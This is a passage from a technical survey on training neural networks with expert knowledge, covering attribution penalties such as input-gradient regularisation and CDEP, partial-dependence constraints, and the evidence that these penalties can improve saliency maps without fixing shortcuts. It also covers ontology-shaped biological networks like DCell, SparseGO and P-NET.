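### The input-gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, apply this procedure to neural networks. Their attribution is the input gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. They minimise

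cross-entropy + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and the last term is a ridge penalty on the network's weights θ. In the middle term, ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k in case n. A_nd is 1 if an expert has marked input d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. An input can therefore be irrelevant in one case but not another, and cases without marks add nothing to the middle term.

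As with CCM EYE, held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the penalty's strength if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about equal in size. A tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference in their tests, but a far larger λ₁ reduced the model to guessing.

The researchers tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in training and is random in testing. An unpenalised network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching a network trained on plain digits. In a second test, they combined four measurements of iris flowers with 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that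 either group could predict the label. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements at test time. With the penalty on those four inputs, accuracy was almost the same whether or not they were removed.

A penalty can work even when few examples are annotated. On small artificial images that two different rules could classify, about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, were enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them.

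The penalty can also help when no expert has marked anything. Ross and colleagues train a model, mark the inputs with its largest gradients as irrelevant, and train another model that has to rely on different inputs. They repeat this to produce several models, and an expert can then choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second model ignored the squares, but some later models began to use them again.

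The penalty slows training. Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. With the penalty, the loss also contains derivatives with respect to the inputs, so the computer has to differentiate twice. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) timed this on Decoy MNIST in *Interpretations are Useful*. One pass through the training data took 11.2 seconds with the penalty and 4.7 without it, and peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes.

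### What the penalty becomes in a linear model

In a linear model, the slope with respect to a feature is simply the feature's weight, and it is the same for every case. If experts mark all the unlabelled features as irrelevant in all N cases, the penalty becomes

λ₁ N Σ w_d², summed over the unlabelled features

This is ridge regression applied only to the unlabelled features, as Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2018. They objected that it leaves the weights dense, meaning few are exactly zero.

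A squared penalty has this effect because it is almost flat near zero. Suppose the features are standardised and uncorrelated, and the unpenalised fit gives one of them a weight of c, perhaps only because of random noise. Minimising ½(w − c)² + ½λw² then gives w = c/(1 + λ). With c = 0.05 and λ = 4, the weight shrinks to 0.01, and no finite λ brings it to zero. A penalty of λ|w| would set it to exactly zero for any λ of 0.05 or more. In the gut-infection data, 4,475 variables had no label, so the squared penalty could leave thousands of tiny weights in the explanation. EYE penalises the absolute values of those weights and can remove them.

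With two classes and a logistic output, the formula of Ross and colleagues also lets a model lower the penalty by becoming less certain, without relying on the marked feature any less relative to the others. If p is the probability of one class, the slope of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to feature d is (1 − 2p)w_d, which is zero when p is ½, whatever the weight w_d. For a deep network with two classes, the slope has the same factor 1 − 2p, multiplied by the slope of the network's log-odds instead of w_d.

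### Penalising the contribution of a whole patch

An input gradient describes the effect of changing one pixel slightly. Rieger and colleagues wanted to penalise larger things, such as a whole coloured patch or an interaction between pixels. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), splits the network's output into two parts:

output = β(x) + γ(x)

β is the contribution of a chosen group of inputs, and γ is everything else. The computer separates the group from the other inputs and carries both parts through the network, layer by layer. The penalty is the absolute difference between the group's score and a target that the expert sets, which is zero for a group that should not matter.

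CDEP calculates the split while making the prediction, so it avoids the second differentiation. In Rieger and colleagues' own test on Decoy MNIST, CDEP took 17.1 seconds per pass and used 0.068 gigabytes of memory, both more than the input-gradient penalty, although they describe it as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient penalties. The savings appear when researchers freeze the early layers of a pre-trained network and train only the last few.

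They did this in their main experiment, on photographs of 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. About half of the benign pictures and none of the malignant ones showed coloured patches, so in this data a patch always meant that the lesion was harmless. A program found the patches by looking for areas whose colour differed from typical Caucasian skin, and CDEP then penalised any contribution from them. The F1 score in the table combines the share of cancers that the model finds with the share of its cancer warnings that are right.

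| Training | AUC, test pictures without patches | F1, test pictures without patches | AUC, all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched pictures left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but by a small margin. Leaving the patched pictures out of training, which needs no attributions, achieved half of CDEP's gain in AUC. The input-gradient penalty did poorly, but this is weak evidence against it because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try few settings.

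Rulers in some of the same photographs were a shortcut that nobody had marked. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous, and in a rough count, rulers or similar measures appeared in 13% of the malignant pictures and 5% of the benign ones. The networks trained with and without CDEP both learned to use the rulers.

CDEP's advantage was clearer when the shortcut had no fixed position in the input. In ColorMNIST, every digit has its own colour in training, and the test set inverts the colours. An ordinary network scored 0.2% on the test set, as did one with the input-gradient penalty. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to penalise attributions to single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and reached 31.0%, well above the 10% expected from guessing but still low. They also made certain words in film reviews predict the label, for example by using "she" only in positive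 reviews and "he" only in negative ones. Accuracy on unbiased reviews containing these pronouns was 64.2% without the penalty and 78.0% with it.

### Marking what matters or what does not

Ross and colleagues penalize only the gradients of irrelevant inputs. They decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because a confident model's output barely changes when its inputs change slightly. Even a crucial input can therefore rightly have a gradient near zero.

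Other methods do set targets for relevant inputs. *Learning credible DNNs via incorporating prior knowledge and model local explanation* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses rationales, the words an expert highlights to justify a label. Training encourages the network's explanations to match the rationales, and where there are none it can require the explanations to be sparse. In the text-classification experiments that Du and colleagues first published in 2019, accuracy did not always improve on the held-out test set, but it did improve on new data from outside that set. A shortcut that works on the training and test sets but not on the new data would produce this pattern.

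Rieger and colleagues also used CDEP to increase the importance of a feature. They trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. An ordinary network recommended jail for 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of white defendants who did not. Hiding race from the network hardly changed this, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When the penalty pushed the network toward using race and its interactions with other features, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

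Incomplete expert knowledge causes a different problem for each kind of mark. If experts mark only what is irrelevant, the network can still use shortcuts they overlooked, as it did with the ruler. If they mark what is relevant and the penalty treats everything else as irrelevant, it can suppress concepts they didn't know about, such as the narrowed windpipe when the mask covers only the lungs. Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty to deleting the marked inputs partly because human marks can be imprecise.

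Recent work tries to obtain better marks, or to obtain them with less effort. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that masks from off-the-shelf segmentation programs can be imprecise and may reduce performance, so its method trains a mask generator together with the classifier. But a mask learned this way is not independent expert knowledge, and it might include a shortcut present in the data. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) sets a target score for each word in a text and penalises the squared difference between the target and the model's own score. *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (2019) had already proposed using additional information about each feature to predict how important it should be.

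*Where Not to Learn* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents that operate phone apps. The method ranks screen regions by how much they contribute to the agent's reasoning and action, then checks whether the top regions overlap with the button the agent should press. The ranking takes a lot of computation, so the method computes it only at intervals during training.

### Constraining the average response

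Experts sometimes know both that a feature is relevant and what shape its effect should take. Engineers, for instance, expect the strength of concrete to grow roughly with the logarithm of its age. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) turns such knowledge into a penalty. *Multicriteria interpretability driven Deep Learning* (Repetto, 2021) had already used soft constraints on the effects of features in a credit-risk model.

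Partial dependence is the average prediction when one feature takes a chosen value v and the others keep the values they have in the data:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, other features of case i)

To find it for concrete aged 28 days, the computer sets the age of every sample to 28, leaves the ingredients alone, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for many ages gives a curve. Training then minimises

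(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average of (PD(v) − h(v))²

where h is the expected curve, here φ₀ ln(age) + φ₁. The expert supplies only the logarithmic shape. The computer first fits φ₀ and φ₁ to the measured strengths, then trains the network towards that curve, and refits the two numbers to the network's own average response after every 50 rounds.

The penalty compares the two curves at a set of values of v, which can be the ages that occur in the training data or evenly spaced ages across a wider range. Claes and colleagues compared both choices on 1,030 samples of concrete, using only 25, 50 or 100 of them for training. The constraint reduced the error most with 25 training samples, and with 100 the unconstrained network was as accurate as the constrained one.

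The choice of values mattered far more when the researchers trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older concrete. Constraining the network at the observed ages brought little or no improvement, but constraining it at evenly spaced ages across the full range brought the error close to that of a network trained on all ages. The result was similar for the acidity of lakes and rivers, where they trained on low-alkalinity water and tested on high-alkalinity water.

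Accuracy outside the training range depends on the expert's formula being right, because samples up to 15 days old cannot show whether the logarithm still holds at 100 days. When Claes and colleagues deliberately supplied inaccurate curves, the method still worked as long as the curve was a reasonable approximation, and even a vague curve greatly reduced the losses outside the range.

A full comparison of N samples takes N² predictions, because each of the N ages requires N predictions. One hundred samples therefore need 10,000 predictions, although a random subset can be used instead. The researchers expect the method to be used mostly where data are scarce.

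An average response can also hide effects in individual cases. Suppose the prediction is x₁ × x₂ and x₁ averages zero. The average response to x₂ is then flat at zero, yet x₂ affects almost every prediction. Such a model could fully satisfy a penalty that requires a flat average response to a shortcut. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining the curves of individual cases as a possible extension.

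### When the map improves and the behaviour does not

Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations describe a model faithfully, correcting the explanations should correct the model. The main objection to the whole approach is that training can satisfy the penalty without correcting the model.

An input-gradient penalty can miss a feature that a network relies on. Suppose x is 1 if a skin photograph contains a patch and 0 if it does not, and a network's output is 3x² − 2x³. The output is 0 without a patch and 1 with one, but its slope, 6x − 6x², is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. Every training picture has one of those two values, so the penalty would not reduce the network's reliance on the patch.

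Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same problem in a trained network. They trained it on points in a plane and penalised its gradient along the vertical axis, which it was supposed to ignore. The boundary between the classes became vertical near every training point but curved in between, so the vertical position still affected the classification. Strong smoothing of the whole network straightened the boundary, but smoothing also flattens the network's response to relevant features. They also proved, for a standard family of random functions, that setting the gradient to zero at the training points limits the effect of the irrelevant feature only if the functions are very smooth.

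*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) looked for the problem in chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources, one of which supplied 90% of the sick patients in training and 10% in testing. In the other, they had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The networks also received masks of the relevant region. The heart task used a circle that excluded the image edges, and the pneumonia task used boxes drawn around signs of the disease.

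The table compares an ordinary network with four alternatives. Like the method of Ross and colleagues, GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, but it takes the gradients of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activity on the full image and on a copy whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled. "Masked training" trains the network only on the shuffled copies. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most important pixels, divided by the area they cover together.

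| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The quality of a network's maps was a poor guide to how well it predicted. For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff produced the best predictions, although its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. In the heart task, masked training gave the highest average AUC without improving the maps.

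The separation is not complete. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 is a large improvement on 0.20, which means the network had largely stopped relying on the reversed shortcut, though it had found nothing to replace it. The penalty of Ross and colleagues may have done worse than GradMask partly because of the factor (1 − 2p), which GradMask avoids, but the experiment did not test this. Viviano and colleagues also warn that their samples were small, that the shifts between training and testing were large, and that a mask cannot exclude a shortcut that lies inside it. In an artificial dataset of crosses and boxes, maps and predictions did improve together.

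In their clothing experiments, where attribution penalties improved the maps far more than the accuracy, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested directly what the models used, by showing each model only the garment and then only the shortcut. The penalties changed accuracy on these two kinds of picture slightly and inconsistently. The improvement in the maps was clearest for attribution methods based on gradients, like the one used in training, and weaker for methods that hide or alter parts of the picture and measure how the prediction changes. We would expect this pattern if training had changed the gradients more than the model's behaviour.

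### Replies to the objection

Dembinsky and colleagues also used the expert's marks to change the training data, adding pictures that showed only the garment to the full pictures. Accuracy without the shortcut rose by up to 4.8 points on average, and the models relied more on the garment. This worked best when the shortcut was a coloured square or a background, which the mask can cut away, and poorly when it was a tint over the whole picture. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the test pictures in which the shortcut was random.

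Heo and colleagues change the data in a different way. They keep the marked region but alter it, and train the network to give the right answer anyway:

loss on the original + α × worst loss after changing the marked inputs by up to κ

In the example with 3x² − 2x³, changes large enough to turn 0 into 1 would reveal the dependence on the patch. Finding the worst change exactly is usually impossible, so the researchers search for a bad one, average over random ones, or calculate a bound that covers all of them.

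This remedy weakens when there are many irrelevant inputs. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with D irrelevant inputs that each equal the outcome in training, and one relevant input that equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input and 0.10 for 90. An attribution penalty acts on every marked input at once. Combining the penalty with altered data worked best in their experiments, cutting the error rate by 20 to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

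Another option is to penalise a better attribution. Integrated gradients, which *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* uses, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. For 3x² − 2x³, the sum from 0 to 1 is 1, so the penalty would detect the patch. But a better attribution does not guarantee better behaviour. Rieger and colleagues tried a related measure, expected gradients, on ColorMNIST, and accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) cites the limited fidelity of gradient-based explanations and uses attributions only to decide which parts of an image to replace to make new training examples.

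Dembinsky and colleagues argue that attribution penalties can still help when the expert's target reflects how the data arise. They cite work on cracks in materials, where the target came from the physical stress field around the crack tip. An outline of a garment or a lung instead shows where a person would look, which may leave out some of the useful evidence.

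## Networks wired to an ontology

An ontology-shaped network has hidden units and connections that copy an ontology, which makes some kinds of reliance on inputs impossible. By contrast, a network can satisfy an attribution penalty and still rely on the inputs that the penalty was meant to discourage it from using. Most ontology-shaped networks make predictions from genes, because biology has thousands of measurements per patient and large, carefully maintained ontologies to organise them.

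### From an ontology to a set of weights

Building such a network takes four steps.

1. Select and prune the terms. *Deep GONet*, which describes a network for diagnosing disease from gene activity, counts 11,991 process terms with relevant genes in the October 2019 Gene Ontology, spread over 19 levels. Many of these terms cover very few genes or nearly repeat their neighbours. Sada Del Real and Rubio (2023), in *Discovering the mechanism of action of drugs with a sparse explainable network*, present SparseGO, which predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. In the version that uses gene activity, they kept a term only if it had at least five annotated genes and at least ten genes that differed from those of its child terms. They also limited the hierarchy to eight levels. When they deleted a term, its genes and child terms moved up to its parents.
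2. Assign the genes. Each gene connects only to the terms it is annotated to.
3. Order the terms by level. Every term goes in a later layer than all of its children. This is always possible because the ontology has no loops.
4. Mask the weights. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the designer writes a mask M from the ontology's links.

A layer then computes

h = f((M * W)x + b)

The vector x holds the values from the layer below, W holds the weights, b holds one constant for each unit, and f is a non-linear function. The symbol * means that the two matrices are multiplied entry by entry, so every weight without a matching link becomes zero.

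Training cannot restore a removed connection, because the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight has the matching entry of M as a factor. Where that entry is 0, the gradient is also 0, and changing the weight would not affect the prediction anyway.

### One pass through a miniature network

Cells repair DNA in several ways, including base-excision repair, which replaces single damaged letters, and nucleotide-excision repair, which cuts out a longer damaged stretch. A small network could have four input genes, a unit for each of these two processes, and a unit for DNA repair above them. OGG1 and UNG take part in base-excision repair, and XPA and XPC in nucleotide-excision repair, so the mask between the genes and the processes is as follows.

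| | OGG1 | UNG | XPA | XPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-excision repair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleotide-excision repair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose W contains these weights at some point in training.

| | OGG1 | UNG | XPA | XPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-excision repair | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Nucleotide-excision repair | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An input is 1 if the tumour has a mutation in the gene and 0 otherwise. This tumour has mutations in OGG1, XPA and XPC, so x = (1, 0, 1, 1). The constants in the hidden layers are zero, and f is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

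The base-excision unit adds 0.5 × 1 and 0.8 × 0 to get 0.5, so its value is tanh(0.5), or 0.46. Without the mask, it would also have received −0.3 from XPA and 0.9 from XPC, making its value tanh(1.1), or 0.80. The nucleotide-excision unit adds 0.7 and 0.5, so its value is tanh(1.2), or 0.83.

The DNA repair unit is linked to both processes, so its mask contains only ones. With weights of 0.6 and 0.9, its value is tanh(0.6 × 0.46 + 0.9 × 0.83), or 0.77. The output layer multiplies this by 2, subtracts 1, and applies the logistic function, which gives a 63% probability that this tumour is aggressive.

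### What the wiring guarantees

A unit can receive signal only from the genes annotated beneath it. If XPC lost its mutation, the base-excision unit would stay at 0.46, regardless of the training data or the weights. The network's structure guarantees this even for patients who differ from those in the training data, whereas a penalty does not.

But the unit may not measure the process it is named after. Training compares only the final prediction with a known outcome and never compares the unit's value with measurements of base-excision repair, so the unit learns whatever function of OGG1 and UNG helps the prediction.

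Even the sign of a unit's value is arbitrary. If the weights into the base-excision unit change to −0.5 and −0.8, its value becomes −0.46. If its weight to the DNA repair unit also changes from 0.6 to −0.6, the prediction is still 63%. A high value in one training run can therefore correspond to a low value in another. To correct for this when averaging pathway scores over several runs, da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference*, flip the sign of any score that correlates negatively with the same pathway's score in the first run.

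A unit can also become important for reasons unrelated to the process it is named after. Tumours often gain or lose long stretches of DNA that contain many genes. Suppose XPC lay on the same stretch as a gene that drives the cancer, and the ontology had no annotation for that other gene. XPC would then predict the outcome because it was gained or lost along with the driver gene, and the network would have to pass XPC's signal through the unit for nucleotide-excision repair. That unit would look important in the explanation even if repair had nothing to do with the disease.

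The source of the knowledge also limits what a unit can represent. Reactome, a database of biological pathways, describes reactions in detail, including which molecules enter them and which control them. Thapa and colleagues note that modellers often keep only the hierarchy of pathway names and reduce each pathway to a set of genes. The network then has no information about which genes activate or block others, so it has to learn the direction of every effect from the data.

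### From symbolic rules to a model of yeast

Building neural networks from existing knowledge is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik converted hand-written rules into networks with a method called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks). A rule such as "if A and B, then C" became a unit C with inputs A and B. With a weight of 4 on each input and a constant of −6, the sum is 2 when both conditions are true and −2 when only one is, so the unit switches on only when the rule applies. They then added weak connections that were not in the rules and trained the network on examples, so that training could correct the rules. In one test, the network had to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

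An ontology contains less information than such rules. It records that nucleotide-excision repair is a kind of DNA repair, but not how the state of one depends on the state of the other. An ontology-shaped network therefore takes only its pattern of connections from the ontology and learns all the weights. But it is stricter than KBANN in one respect, because training can't restore a connection that the mask has removed.

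Chen and Lu (2018), in *Making deep learning models transparent*, describe an intermediate approach in which a deep belief network learned hierarchical patterns from gene-activity data. These patterns corresponded to the cell's signalling system, but units learned this way do not come with names.

DCell, a model of baker's yeast, has 2,526 subsystems, each named after a Gene Ontology term and arranged in the ontology's hierarchy. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018) described it in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*. The inputs represent which genes a yeast strain lacks, and a single neuron at the top represents how well the strain grows. Each subsystem has 20 to 1,075 neurons, which take input from the subsystem's children and send output to its parents. The Ideker Lab, which developed DCell, calls such networks visible because their layers correspond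 to the components and pathways of a cell.

Ma and colleagues trained DCell on several million genotypes, mostly strains with two deleted genes, and its predictions of growth were nearly as accurate as laboratory observations. Using the model, they found that about a fifth of the cell's subsystems (484) accounted for 80% of the importance for growth. The states of some subsystems followed Boolean logic, behaving like an AND or an OR of simpler states.

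DCell and its successor DrugCell measure a term's importance in the same way, which Sada Del Real and Rubio explain. The measure compares two ridge regressions that predict the outcome, one from the term's own neurons and the other from the neurons of its children. A term scores highly if its own neurons predict better, so high scores go to terms where the network combines information in a new way. A term that passed on a vital signal from one of its children unchanged would score poorly.

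### DrugCell and SparseGO

DrugCell predicts how well a drug kills a line of cancer cells. Its first branch is an ontology-shaped network with 2,086 Gene Ontology terms, whose inputs are the mutations of 3,008 genes. Its second branch is an ordinary network that takes the drug's chemical structure, encoded as 2,048 zeros and ones. A few final layers combine their outputs. The training data were 509,294 pairs of a cell line and a drug.

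*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers. It reports that DrugCell's developers compared it with an unlabelled network of the same depth and sparsity. The two were about equally accurate, and DrugCell was more accurate than a model that did not use deep learning.

Sada Del Real and Rubio's SparseGO keeps DrugCell's design but stores only the connections that exist. A masked matrix is almost all zeros, and a computer that treats it as an ordinary matrix stores and multiplies every one. With the same ontology and data as DrugCell, SparseGO trained in 80% less time and used 94% less memory on the graphics processor. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.784, against 0.777 for DrugCell. These reductions in time and memory let the researchers replace the 3,008 mutations used as inputs with the activity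 of 14,457 genes.

These correlations overstate how much the ontology branch contributes. Some drugs kill far more cells than others in almost every cell line, and a model can predict this from the drug alone. For any one drug, the drug branch gives the same output for every cell line, so only the ontology branch can account for differences between cell lines. The average correlation within a single drug was about 0.4 for both models. Sada Del Real and Rubio conclude that it is much easier to predict a drug's overall effectiveness than to find the cell lines that are especially sensitive to it.

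On cell lines not seen in training, SparseGO's predictions had a correlation of 0.833 when the input was gene activity and 0.742 when it was mutations. For unseen drugs, the correlation was only about 0.3 with either input. The ontology doesn't help much with new drugs because it organises the cell's genes, not the drug's chemistry.

### P-NET and prostate cancer

P-NET applies the same principle to data from patients. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it to distinguish primary tumours from castration-resistant ones, which have usually spread and keep growing despite treatment that suppresses male hormones. They used data from 1,013 patients, 333 of whom had castration-resistant cancer.

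P-NET has units for 9,229 genes and just over 3,000 pathways from Reactome. Each gene unit receives three inputs, which record whether the gene has a mutation, extra copies or a deletion. Five layers of pathways sit above the genes, ordered from specific to general. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a network with the same units and every possible connection would have more than 270 million. Most of the difference comes from the first layer, which would need about 255 million weights if all 27,687 inputs fed all 9,229 gene units.

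On 204 test tumours, P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93 and classified 83% correctly. Always answering "primary" would be right for about two thirds of the patients. P-NET did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. On two further groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones. Patients whose primary tumours it wrongly labelled as resistant were more likely to later have a rise in the blood marker that signals a return of the cancer.

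Elmarakeby and colleagues also compared P-NET with a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. With the same number of weights, the dense network had a lower average AUC at every sample size from 100 to 811. The difference was statistically significant for samples of up to 500, which fits the idea that prior knowledge helps most when data are scarce.

A dense network limited to the same number of weights as P-NET is at a disadvantage. If it takes the same 27,687 inputs, 71,000 weights are enough for only two or three units in its first hidden layer. A second network, with as many units as P-NET and 14 million weights, also did worse than P-NET. The paper describes a hybrid with the same number of weights, 14 million, in which the first layer stays sparse and the later ones are dense. Neither comparison shows whether the biological content of the connections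 mattered, since a sparse network with randomised connections might have done as well.

### How P-NET led to MDM4

To find out what P-NET relied on, Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's output with its output for a reference input. It divides the whole difference among the units of a layer. They summed each unit's contributions over the test patients and took the absolute value of the sum. A unit's contributions could therefore cancel out if it raised some patients' scores and lowered others'.

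They also corrected for units that belong to very many pathways. If a unit's number of connections was more than five standard deviations above the average, they divided its score by its number of connections. Without the correction, heavily annotated genes could rank highly just because they have more routes to the output.

The highest-ranked genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to be involved in advanced prostate cancer. Several pathways related to TP53, which protects against tumours, were important in different layers. When the researchers traced these pathways back to their genes, they also found MDM4, which can block the protein that TP53 encodes. MDM4's role in resistance to treatment was not well understood.

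Laboratory evidence supported the finding. In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene sequences, prostate cancer cells that made extra MDM4 were more resistant to the drug enzalutamide. When Elmarakeby and colleagues disabled MDM4 in four cell lines, the number of living cells fell by about 50 to 80%. A drug that blocks MDM4 worked better on cells with an intact TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one, as expected if MDM4 acts by blocking TP53. The drug also blocks the related protein MDM2, so this last result doesn't show the effect of blocking MDM4 alone.

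The experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, but weaker evidence for the wiring. They tested a gene, which is an input to the network, rather than whether a pathway unit measures its pathway's activity. A simple gene-by-gene comparison could also have detected that resistant tumours had many extra copies of MDM4 far more often than primary tumours did (P < 0.00001). P-NET's contribution was to draw attention to MDM4 among thousands of genes by linking it to TP53. The reliability of such a ranking also depends on whether it stays the same after retraining, and Selby and colleagues warn that explanations from these networks can change with the random starting weights.

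### One neuron per term or several

Designers differ widely in how much they let a term represent.

| Network | Prediction | Source of the hierarchy | Neurons per term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCell | Growth of yeast | Gene Ontology | 20 to 1,075 |
| DrugCell and SparseGO | Response of cancer cells to drugs | Gene Ontology | 6 |
| P-NET | Primary or resistant prostate cancer | Reactome | 1 |

Like a linear final layer, a single tanh neuron can't represent a process that goes wrong when exactly one of two genes is mutated. With two neurons, one can respond when at least one gene is mutated and the other only when both are, and the parent term can subtract the second from the first. Ma and colleagues give a similar reason for DCell's large banks of neurons. They say that parts of a cell often have several functions and that their states are too complex for one number.

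In the mask, each 1 becomes a block of ones that connects every neuron of the child term to every neuron of the parent term. With six neurons per term, a block contains 36 weights.

Extra neurons make the explanation harder to read. SparseGO produces six attribution scores for each term, and someone has to decide how to combine them. A term with many neurons may also not summarise its genes at all. If it had 20 neurons and ten genes, it could use one neuron for each gene and pass all ten values up unchanged. The wiring would still restrict where the signal came from, but the term would do little more than label a group of genes. Selby and colleagues found that most designs use at most one neuron for each gene or pathway, which is easier to interpret but may reduce accuracy.

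### Outputs at every level

In a deep network, the terms near the genes are many steps away from the outcome, and training may give them little guidance. DCell and P-NET therefore have auxiliary outputs, which predict the outcome directly from intermediate terms. The training objective becomes a weighted sum of errors:

total loss = v₁ × loss at level 1 + v₂ × loss at level 2 + …

P-NET has one such output after each hidden layer. The later layers have fewer units and fit the data less easily, so Elmarakeby and colleagues gave their errors larger weights v.

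Auxiliary outputs encourage every level to carry information about the outcome. The units become more useful for prediction, but not better measures of the processes they are named after. A unit for DNA repair learns to predict cancer from the repair genes, and the best predictor may differ from how fast the cell repairs its DNA.

P-NET's final prediction is the average of the outputs from all its layers, including the gene layer. Part of the prediction therefore comes from the genes without passing through any pathway, and an explanation in terms of pathways doesn't cover that part.

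### Links that skip levels

Links in the Gene Ontology can skip levels. A gene may be annotated to DNA repair in general but to neither of the two specific processes in the miniature network. A term can also have one parent directly above it and another several levels higher. A mask between neighbouring layers cannot represent these links.

SparseGO adds a virtual node for a term or gene on each level that its link would otherwise skip. A gene annotated only to DNA repair would get a virtual node on the level of the two processes, and its signal would pass through that node. Other designs allow direct links across layers. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* gives the example of knowledge-primed neural networks, in which each node is a gene or protein and each connection is a documented regulatory relationship.

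### Genes without annotation

A gene with no annotation has nowhere to connect in the network, and the simplest solution is to leave it out. SparseGO's gene-activity model uses 14,457 of the 19,221 genes in its dataset, keeping those that have annotations and fit into the network. The other quarter cannot affect any prediction, however informative they are. Well-studied genes also tend to have more annotations, so explanations from such a network will favour biology that researchers have already examined.

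Some designers add units with no biological name that connect to every input. Selby and colleagues call a layer "mixed" if it contains both named and unnamed units. They found four such designs, compared with 35 that had fully connected hidden layers whose units have no biological meaning. Cox-PASNet and MiNet, two models that predict survival, add information such as a patient's age near the end of the network, after the pathway layers.

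Like the sidechannels around a set of known concepts, these additions can recover missing information but also let the prediction bypass the named terms. Selby and colleagues observe that designers often don't explain why they included such layers. Deep GONet compromises by keeping all the connections and penalising those outside the ontology.

The choice of ontology may matter as much as any of these decisions, but few researchers have studied it. Reactome and KEGG, another pathway database, were the most common sources in the review, followed by the Gene Ontology. One network, PINNet, performed differently depending on which source it used. Of the 86 papers, 54 compared the proposed model with an ordinary neural network, but only 22 compared it with another biologically informed one.

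### Pathway scores without an outcome

Most of these networks learn from a known outcome, such as drug response. The pathway activity autoencoder of da Costa Avelar and colleagues learns without one. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here a separate small network for each pathway p receives only the measurements x_p that belong to that pathway's genes, and turns them into one activity score:

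a_p = E_p(x_p)

A second network, the decoder D, estimates the full set of measurements x from all the scores a. Training minimises the squared difference between D(a) and x.

In P-NET, training shapes a pathway's score to help predict resistance, whereas in the autoencoder it shapes the score to help reconstruct the molecules in the tumour. The autoencoder's score is arguably closer to a summary of the pathway, but it is still not a direct measurement. The decoder receives every score, so training may also adjust a pathway's score to help reconstruct genes outside that pathway.

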